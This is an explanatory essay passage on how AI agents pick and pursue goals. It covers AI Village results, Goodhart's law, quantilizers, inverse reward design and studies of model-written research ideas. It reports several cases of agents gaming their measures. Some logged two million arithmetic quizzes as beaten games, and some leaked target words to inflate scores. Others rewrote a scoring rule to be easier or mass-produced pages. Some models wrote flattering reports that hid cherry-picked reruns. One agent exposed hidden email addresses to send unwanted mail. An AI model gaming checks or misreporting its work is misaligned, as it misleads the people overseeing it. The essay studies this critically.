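Not all of these disappointing results count against the agents' choice of goal. Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts to help, a fraction *q* of them reach someone, and each person reached gains *b* on average. The good it does is then

*U* = *n* × *q* × *b*.

An agent can see *n* from its own computer. It usually has to ask other people about *q* and *b*.

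In some cases *q* stayed low because the agents lacked access. Reddit blocked them, they had no working credentials for part of GitHub, and in June 2026 GitHub temporarily suspended the whole group's account. The rules on outreach also limited how many people they could tell about the first-aid site. People can remove many of these obstacles, and an agent's failure to get past them shows little about its judgement.

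Other failures came from a lack of skill. The agents invented email addresses and mistyped a document's identifier, then spent hours on the broken link. Newer models do better. AI Village reports that agents from late 2025 stayed on task longer and tended to be more truthful than those from earlier that year, and the first-aid team put a site online in minutes, whereas the poverty team had needed days.

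More skill would not have helped with the kindness goal, because Claude Opus 4.5 could already reach people. It discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the programmer's email address, even when their profile hides it, and its emails to Pike, Abramov and van Rossum all arrived. But *b* was close to zero for many recipients and negative for some, so a more skilful agent would have annoyed more people.

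The suffering goal is harder to classify because its low reach looks like a problem of access, but the agents chose a project that depended on finding readers when they already needed approval to contact strangers. An agent that took this limit seriously might have looked for an organisation that already had readers and requested approval to ask what it needed. Choosing a good goal includes choosing one the agent can achieve. The poverty team has a better excuse, because it discovered most of its obstacles along the way.

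The same reasoning explains why the charity goal went best. A donation is already the result of a successful attempt, so the dollar total reflected both *n* and *q*, and GiveWell's research gave the agents an outside estimate of *b*. For the other goals, the agents counted much earlier steps, such as finishing a page or sending an email. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, suggests that open-ended goals have no built-in measure of success, so agents create their own signals that the work is done, and often choose the wrong ones. However, the kindness goal did come with a scoring rule, and the agents replaced it with one that was easier to satisfy.

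### Two million sums

In the same week as the suffering goal, a separate team of less capable agents had the non-charitable goal of beating as many games as they could. Several of them wrote programs that answered arithmetic quizzes in an endless loop and logged each quiz as a completed game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 logged more than two million. Binksmith then wrote that arithmetic "has basically zero impressiveness" and isn't a video game. Within two days the team had finished sixteen different games, including several long text adventures from the 1980s.

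The same agents could access real games and beat them, so neither access nor skill explains the sums. They had found an activity that arguably fitted the instruction and that a program could repeat without limit. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) includes the staff's message for the following week, in which they confirmed that many agents had used solvers instead of playing and asked the agents not to use any code.

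A gaming goal is weak evidence about charitable ones, since an agent might take suffering more seriously than a score. But from July 6 to November 9, 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a charitable goal, to "maximize animal wellbeing in the world". AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, records that it built an animal welfare website and went on to make roughly 122,729 pages, or about 1,360 per weekday, announcing milestones as the number grew. Each new page raised the count, but it could help an animal only if someone read it and then acted differently.

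## Why a goal that tracks the good can stop tracking it when pursued

An animal welfare website with fifty good pages probably helps more animals than one with five, so page count is a reasonable measure of progress while the site is small. By page 122,729, the count measured little except how fast the agent could write. The agent counted pages the same way throughout, but it had gone far past the range in which more pages meant more help. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

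### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four forms.

Regressional Goodhart comes from imperfect measurement. If an agent ranks charities by their estimated benefit, the top of its list will tend to include some whose benefit it overestimated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

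Extremal Goodhart happens when an agent pushes a measure outside the range where anyone has checked it. Suppose an agent runs a nutrition programme and judges its success by how much vitamin A it delivers. More vitamin A improves the health of children who get too little, but very large doses are poisonous. The rule the agent learned from ordinary cases may have been too simple, or the world may work differently past some boundary. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

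In causal Goodhart, the agent changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Children in homes with many books tend to read well, partly because parents who buy books also read to their children. An agent that sends free books to every home raises the number of books but not the number of parents who read aloud. The agents in the AI Village made a similar mistake when they counted sent emails as acts of kindness.

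Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the authorities in colonial Hanoi tried to get rid of rats by paying a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails. If a charity's agent paid volunteers for each completed call, it would probably get many short calls.

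A model choosing between written proposals has not yet acted on any of them, so the regressional and extremal forms matter most at that stage. Causal failures start when the model acts, and adversarial failures start when other people learn what it rewards.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure. In the regressional case, the relationship between measure and goal can stay exactly the same, and the option that scores highest will still tend to be worse than its score suggests.

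### Picking the best of a hundred proposals

Suppose a model writes a batch of proposals and gives each a score *P*, which is the proposal's true value *U* plus an error *X*:

*P* = *U* + *X*.

Let *U* and *X* be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. *U* has variance 1, so a proposal with a value of 1 is one standard deviation better than average. *X* has variance *σ*². The model is unbiased, in that it overrates proposals as often as it underrates them.

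For normal variables like these, the best prediction of *U* from *P* is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of *U* and *P* divided by the variance of *P*. Since the error is unrelated to *U*, the covariance is just the variance of *U*, which is 1. The variance of *P* is 1 + *σ*². The expected true value of a proposal with score *P* is therefore

E[*U* | *P*] = *P* / (1 + *σ*²).

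If *σ*² is 1, value and error vary equally, so on average half of any score comes from value. If *σ*² is 4, the share falls to a fifth.

The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *σ*²), so the highest score averages 2.51 × √(1 + *σ*²). The true value of the proposal with that score averages 2.51 / √(1 + *σ*²). The table gives these figures for three batch sizes, along with the value of the proposal a perfect judge would pick.

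| Proposals | Perfect judge's pick | Winning score, *σ*² = 1 | Winner's true value, *σ*² = 1 | Winning score, *σ*² = 4 | Winner's true value, *σ*² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The gap between the winning proposal's score and its value grows with the number of proposals. The winner is usually both good and lucky in its scoring, and a larger batch contains more extreme examples of each. The winning score rises with batch size while luck's share of it stays the same, so the amount of luck in it rises too. The loss *L*, the shortfall from the best available option, also grows. With *σ*² at 1, it averages about 0.4 for ten proposals and 0.9 for 1,000.

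*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* connects this effect to the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of a chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate. It concludes that even weak optimisation for a measure makes it more likely to miss the real target. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because the winner's true value goes up with every additional proposal and is well above zero, the value of a proposal picked at random. A charity worker who understood this would still take the top proposal but would expect less from it than its score suggests.

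Scoring proposals more accurately often helps more than generating more of them. With an error variance of 4, the best-scoring of 10,000 proposals would be worth only about 1.7, slightly less than the best-scoring of 100 when the variance is 1. Averaging four assessments would cut the variance from 4 to 1, but only if their errors were independent, and four answers from the same model probably share many mistakes.

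*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional form is the easiest to beat, because an agent can "just use Bayes!" and shrink each score according to how unreliable it is. If every score is equally unreliable, this lowers expectations without changing the ranking, but if reliability varies, the ranking can change. For example, a well-studied project with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, while a speculative one with a score of 5 and an error variance of 9 has an expected value of 0.5. An agent that compares raw scores would choose the speculative one. The correction requires a good estimate of the error variance, though, and a model that is overconfident about its scores will shrink them too little.

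### When a few errors are enormous

The result above depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are much more common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved what happens when someone accepts only options that score at least *t*, and then keeps raising *t*.

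Suppose the error is independent of true value. If its tail is light enough, and there is no upper limit on *U*, then expected true value rises without limit as *t* does. But if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the tail of *U* is sufficiently lighter, then

E[*U* | *P* ≥ *t*] → E[*U*] as *t* → ∞.

Options that pass an extremely demanding test are no better on average than untested options. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

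A very high score can come from high value or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 10 is then about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10, because two fairly unusual numbers are much more common than one extraordinary one. Now suppose that values stay normal but the chance of an error larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³, so that doubling the size makes an error an eighth as common. An ordinary proposal with a value of 0 and an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times as likely as a good one with a value of 5 and an error of 5. Raising the threshold for choosing a proposal helps at first, but for large *t* the expected value of a proposal scoring at least *t* is roughly 3/*t*, which falls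 from 0.3 at a threshold of 10 to 0.03 at 100.

Estimates of how much good a project will do could easily have heavy-tailed errors. People often make these estimates by multiplying uncertain numbers, such as how many people a project reaches, how many respond, and how much each one gains. The product of several independent errors tends to follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Kimi K2.6 made an error of this kind when it suggested that draft translations of the first-aid guides would reach 2.4 billion people, and no careful estimate for an ordinary project could have matched that figure.

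However, true value may be heavy-tailed too. A few projects might do thousands of times as much good as a typical one, so some extreme scores would be accurate. The theorem applies only when the errors have the heavier tail. Capping scores is also risky if value is heavy-tailed. A cap limits the effect of wild estimates, but it also prevents an agent from telling an exceptional project from a good one. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses if its designers capped its reward.

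Similar errors can affect a model's training, which shapes the goals it later proposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards usually come from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stayed close to zero.

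They then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text and running an automated search for text with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one set was ambiguous. That is reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which optimising hard against small reward models eventually reduced true performance. This shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent.

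Their preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent of value. Text that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. They also show that the problem can occur even when errors average zero at every level of value. In their example, *U* is normally distributed, proposals with values between −1 and 1 have large normal errors, and all other proposals have none. The highest scores then nearly always go to the middling proposals. They give the limit of expected true value as zero, but it should be 1, because proposals at the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Either way, raising the threshold eventually stops helping to find exceptional proposals. A model that scores unusual proposals accurately but ordinary ones erratically would have this problem.

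El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the law without assuming that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which matters because an agent's errors often depend on value, as with the unwelcome thank-you emails.

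### Leaving out something people value

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still do harm if it covers only some of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with *L* features that people value and a robot whose objective mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They assume that:

- people always prefer more of each feature;
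- resources are limited, and more of any feature uses more of them;
- the objective rises with each feature it mentions, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go;
- nobody changes the objective along the way;
- for any level of true value, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the robot eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The robot has no reason to keep resources in features the objective omits, so it can always take a little more from them and spend it on features the objective includes. If the last assumption fails, the result fails for at least one incomplete objective. The assumption holds, for example, when each feature yields less and less benefit for the resources it uses and some further technical conditions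 are met.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a small example of this model. Its example uses happiness and beauty, but the same numbers can describe a phone service for lonely people. Let *x* be how many people the service reaches and *y* how much attention each one gets, both on arbitrary scales. True value is *x* + *y*, but the agent's target is *x* alone. Neither number can fall below zero, and the budget limits 2^*x* + 2^*y* to at most 20.

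| Stage | Reach, *x* | Attention, *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget all spent on reach | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| A third of attention gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two thirds gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| No attention left | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first, almost to its maximum of 6.64. After that, the agent can increase reach only by reducing attention, and each trade is worse than the last. A supervisor who checked early would have found that the goal was working.

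Neth objects that the theorem requires an omitted feature to be able to fall very low, and many can't. If the phone service starts with *x* and *y* both at 2, pursuing reach alone raises true value from 4 to 4.25, because attention stops at zero. If attention could fall to −10, perhaps because the calls were upsetting people, true value would end up near −5.7. Neth also objects that the theorem's last assumption rules out any standard on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can do harm under such a standard. So the theorem proves that an incomplete goal can be disastrous in the long run, but not that every such goal makes things worse. An agent with $2,000 and a week to spend it may never get past the stage where everything improves.

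A model that writes its own goal may leave out fewer of the things people care about, since it can list many of them, probably more than a hurried charity worker would. But it will then choose targets it can count, and the theorem applies if even one valued feature is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same problem in a system that recommends posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but they leave out the last two because they are harder to measure. In the simulation, true value ended below its starting level whichever two of the four features the designers included.

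They offer two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted feature constant, so any gain on the objective is a real gain. This works in the model, but in practice the robot would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the second, a person regularly updates the objective, each time including the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for as long as some features matter more than others, if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. The person must also remain able to intervene, which is the subject of the off-switch game.

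An agent that sets itself a new goal every round gets the second remedy's guarantee only if each new goal addresses what the last one left out. The charity worker's agent replaced a target of 300 calls with a target of 1,000, which still left out the same things. To get the benefit, someone would have to check after each round what had got worse and include it in the next goal.

### Choosing at random from the better options

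If trouble comes from pushing a measure to its extreme, an agent could optimize that measure less strongly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an agent, called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the base weights. When *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

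The point of doing this is a guarantee. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, meaning any harm that the proxy misses, and suppose this is never negative. Because the quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the base distribution, it can pick any remaining action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution would. Its expected hidden cost therefore obeys

E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ E[*c* | base] / *q*.

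Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans an experienced charity worker might come up with would do 5,000 units of hidden damage, and the others would do none. The average hidden damage is 0.5 units. If the damaging plan scores highest, an agent that maximises the proxy will choose it every time and do 5,000 units of damage. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 will choose it at most one time in 1,000, so its expected damage is at most 5 units. Taylor proved that no other strategy can guarantee the same limit on expected damage, whatever the hidden damage of each plan, and achieve a higher expected score.

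When the proxy is reasonably good, this safer method gives worse results on average. In the earlier example with 100 proposals and an error variance of 1, picking at random from the ten with the highest scores gives an expected true value of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for picking the top one.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. The base distribution may then look safe on average because a few wonderful hidden effects make up for a few terrible ones, and a quantilizer could discard the wonderful ones and keep the rest. *When to use quantilization*, a post about the same work, argues that unlimited effects in both directions are the better model for a fully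 general, autonomous task, and making the world better is about as general as a task can be.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In one, the aim was to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the proxy fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human-controlled runs did better than the maximising agent on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with *q* at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, one of which was a pinball game where the theory did offer a guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and could at best approximate the ideal strategy.

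When a model writes the goal, the main difficulty is deciding where the base distribution should come from. One could use proposals from experienced charity staff and let the agent choose from the better ones. That keeps the guarantee meaningful, because people have some idea of how much harm ordinary charity projects do. But it also makes the model much less likely to find something people had overlooked, which was the reason for asking it.

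If the quantilizer draws on the model's own proposals instead, the guarantee still holds, but it only limits the expected harm to ten times that of a typical proposal, and nobody knows how harmful that is. In the AI Village, mass emailing was a typical action, so a quantilizer based on the agents' usual behaviour would have done little to prevent it. Some models also choose the same thing nearly every time, so picking at random from the top tenth of their proposals would give much the same goal as before.

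Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes separately in each round with *q* at 0.1, a harmful sequence of six choices can become up to 10⁶ times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing a complete six-round plan at the start would limit the factor to ten, but the agent couldn't respond to what it learned during those rounds.

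### Treating a written goal as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent still optimises, but it treats its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted.

In their example, Alice is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours dirt paths and doesn't mention lava. If the robot then comes across lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through. But a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the situations Alice considered, because none of them contained lava. The robot should therefore treat Alice's preference about lava as unknown.

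The method makes this precise with Bayes' rule. Let *g* be the stated goal, *v* a possible true standard, and *M* the situation that the designer had in mind. The probability that the designer would write *g* is

Pr(*g* | *v*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* × *v*(*g*, *M*)),

where *v*(*g*, *M*) is how well things go in *M*, by standard *v*, if the robot pursues *g*. The number *β* represents how good the designer is at writing goals. The robot works backwards from *g* to find which standards are plausible, and then chooses the plan whose worst result across those standards is best.

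In simulated tests, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched began to give different readings, because they headed for a target that both sensors detected. The advantage was smaller when the designer's reward relied on a program that classified all ground as grass, dirt or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

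The charity worker's agent could use the same reasoning. Suppose whoever set the target of 300 calls was imagining ordinary calls of about 15 minutes. With calls of that length, counting calls would lead to the same plans as counting real conversations, so the agent can't tell from the target which one matters. Once the agent notices that its plan involves two-minute calls, it should stop relying on the count, because the target was set with longer calls in mind. A cautious agent would make longer calls or ask.

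Here, though, the language model wrote the target itself, so working backwards from the target reveals what the model intended. The only direct evidence of what the charity worker wants is the phrase "make the world better", which fits almost any standard. The worker's approval of the written goal adds a little more evidence, but someone who approves one sensible goal would probably have approved many others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also represent designers' mistakes in a simple way that doesn't allow for systematic bias. A language model that consistently chooses countable targets would make the same kind of mistake in every goal, and the method would treat that pattern as evidence about what is good.

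Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution makes their robot avoid unfamiliar things whether they are bad or good, so it would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as lava. An agent meant to find good causes that nobody has noticed could therefore avoid much of what it is looking for.

They expected follow-up questions to be an important part of the answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed that idea by having the system choose the most informative questions to ask a person about which reward functions they prefer. This substantially outperformed the original method in the paper's test environments. It also suits goals that a model has written, because it brings the person's judgement back in. An agent could ask the charity worker to choose between 300 short calls and 20 long conversations, and would learn more from the answer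 than from approval of a goal to "reduce loneliness". But the agent can ask only about differences it thinks of, and the person still has to predict which option would help more.

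## Whether proposals that look good turn out well

The earlier calculations about picking the top-scoring proposal assumed that the errors in the scores had a variance of 1 or 4, and the results depended heavily on which value was used. To measure the actual variance, someone has to score a set of proposals, carry all of them out, and score the results. A charity normally carries out only the proposals it liked, so it never learns how the others would have done. Researchers have run the full experiment with ideas for AI research, which people can test in a few months.

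### Ideas that experts found novel

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from specialists in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine specialists each wrote one proposal on a topic such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. It removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it.

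Seventy-nine specialists then reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. The study involved 104 people, some of whom both wrote and reviewed proposals. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the model's proposals 5.64 for novelty and the specialists' proposals 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests. The model's proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

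The specialists probably did not submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, close to their median. The reviewers also cared much more about whether an idea was interesting than whether anyone could carry it out. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility.

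The reviewers didn't agree with one another much either. Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 71.9% on finished papers submitted to a large AI conference, where reviewers can see results.

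### A hundred hours of work per idea

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Twenty-four got an idea from the model and 19 got one from a specialist. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 specialists reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

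| Score out of 10 | Specialists' ideas, before | Specialists' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost 1.98 points overall, compared with 0.63 for the specialists' ideas, and fell significantly further on all four measures. They also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference isn't statistically significant. The experiment shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but it doesn't establish whether the model's ideas were worse.

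The people who worked on the model's ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113. This difference probably explains little, since reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally for code quality and for sticking to the original idea. Six of the model's proposals included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion. A bigger factor was that reviewers of the bare proposals tended to assume the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it did. One reviewer of a proposal wrote that the idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements".

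Selection may also have contributed. The agent submitted its favourites from a large pool of ideas, while each specialist wrote only one. If the features that impressed the agent also impressed human reviewers, its favourites' initial scores would have been inflated.

The correlation between early and late scores matters more than the averages when choosing between proposals. It was −0.09 overall for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the specialists'. An error variance of 4, the worse of the two cases calculated earlier, would give a correlation of 0.45. The measured correlations are rough, because with a sample of 24 the true value could be 0.3, and disagreement among the final reviewers would also pull the measured figure towards zero. But even with a correlation of 0.3, the top-scoring idea out of ten would be only about half a standard deviation better than one picked at random, compared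 with one and a half for a perfect judge's choice.

These were ideas for prompting language models, so the figures may not carry over to charitable projects, though the reason for the drop probably does. A charity worker who reads "reduce loneliness among people over 75" is likely to picture the calls going well.

### What newer models have changed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones can test their own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's written ideas into code and runs the experiments automatically. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to do mathematics. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%. When the system fed results back to the model and asked for further ideas, accuracy rose to 69.4%, just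 above the best solution from students on a Stanford course (68.8%). On a second task, training a small language model as fast as possible, the same approach cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

Some of a newer model's ideas work, and a system that tries them all can find the ones that do, but that is different from knowing in advance which will work. Si and colleagues still say that language models often produce ideas that look plausible but turn out to be ineffective, and the gains came from running hundreds of experiments.

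Feedback also had side effects. Training the model that wrote the ideas, with the results as a reward, improved its average idea but not its best one, because it settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. During early development, models also found ways to raise the score by letting the network see the words it was supposed to predict, which is useless for anything else. The researchers had to change the scoring code to prevent this.

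In a similar contest without internet access, the AI company Prime Intellect found that recent models differed greatly in the experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method.

AI is nonetheless speeding up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), while AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

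### The model as judge of its own work

An agent working alone has to do that judging itself. The 2024 experiment included a small test of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the ideas it had written, and one of the researchers picked favourites from the same pool by hand. Reviewers gave the researcher's picks 5.34 overall and the model's picks 4.85, and only 17 of the 49 ideas were on both lists. The best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time. The same judge had picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions with 71.4% accuracy, so its accuracy on submissions was a poor guide to its accuracy on ideas.

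Model judges may also pay attention to the wrong things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reviewing papers focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts did.

A particular worry is self-preference, a grader's tendency to rate its own output above work by others that is at least as good. A model gives high probability to the kind of text it writes, so it may rate its own proposals as natural and well argued for reasons unrelated to their merits. High scores for its own work could also come from general leniency. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to have the model grade its own work and other people's by the same standard.

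Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how agents assess their own work over a whole project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was how to control the characters that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The original authors graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

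A second copy of the model reviewed the finished draft without seeing anything else. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it was milder than they were, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. The most lenient reviewer was an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts, so self-preference can't have been the main problem here. Both agents gave the tool's favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

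The agents also made poor use of the criticism. They answered serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never tried a new approach. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent gave up on all six of its ideas within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, decided to argue that no such detector could work. Both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. An agent can therefore recognise that its project is failing and carry on anyway, as the first-aid team in the AI Village did after reporting that its reach was about zero.

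This evidence comes from only two projects, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that they can't tell how good the automatic reviewer was, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

### Flattering reports

The agents in that study reported their disappointing results honestly, but other agents didn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol's method slowed training down, and after adjusting for that, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable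 5's method achieved no gain.

Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. With ten repeats, the best score of a useless method would be about 1.5 standard deviations above its average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the methods as newer than they were.

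An agent can mislead its readers without appearing to know that it is doing so. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's ordinary work and graded them as they would grade an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs couldn't return one. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A charity's agent could make the same mistake if it phoned people during working hours, when many can't answer, and concluded that they didn't want to talk.

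In that round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in the next round, which included their successors, none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

### Why mathematics went so much better

GPT-6 Astra is also one of the strongest mathematical systems anyone has built, so it would be strange to call it unskilled. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

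Mathematics is unusual in that a proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can test every step against fixed rules, so a proof with a gap fails even if it is persuasive. Developers can use this check to reward correct answers during training, and afterwards a model can make many attempts and discard the ones that fail.

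Suppose that a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at some problem. With a perfect checker and 500 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Without a checker, the model has to submit one attempt, so its chance of success is 1%. Making the model ten times as skilled raises that to 10%, which in this example is a far smaller gain than the checker provides.

Most of this advantage disappears if the checker is unreliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts are good, and the checker passes all of them but also passes one bad attempt in ten. It would pass 10 good attempts and 99 bad ones, so only about 9% of what it passed would be good. More attempts wouldn't improve that share. The human reviewers in the 2024 study were much worse checkers than this, and so were the model judges.

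Comparing Astra's scores in mathematics with its score at Epoch doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the tasks differ in other ways. But the pattern is consistent with the experiments with research ideas, where models made real progress once a program could measure each result.

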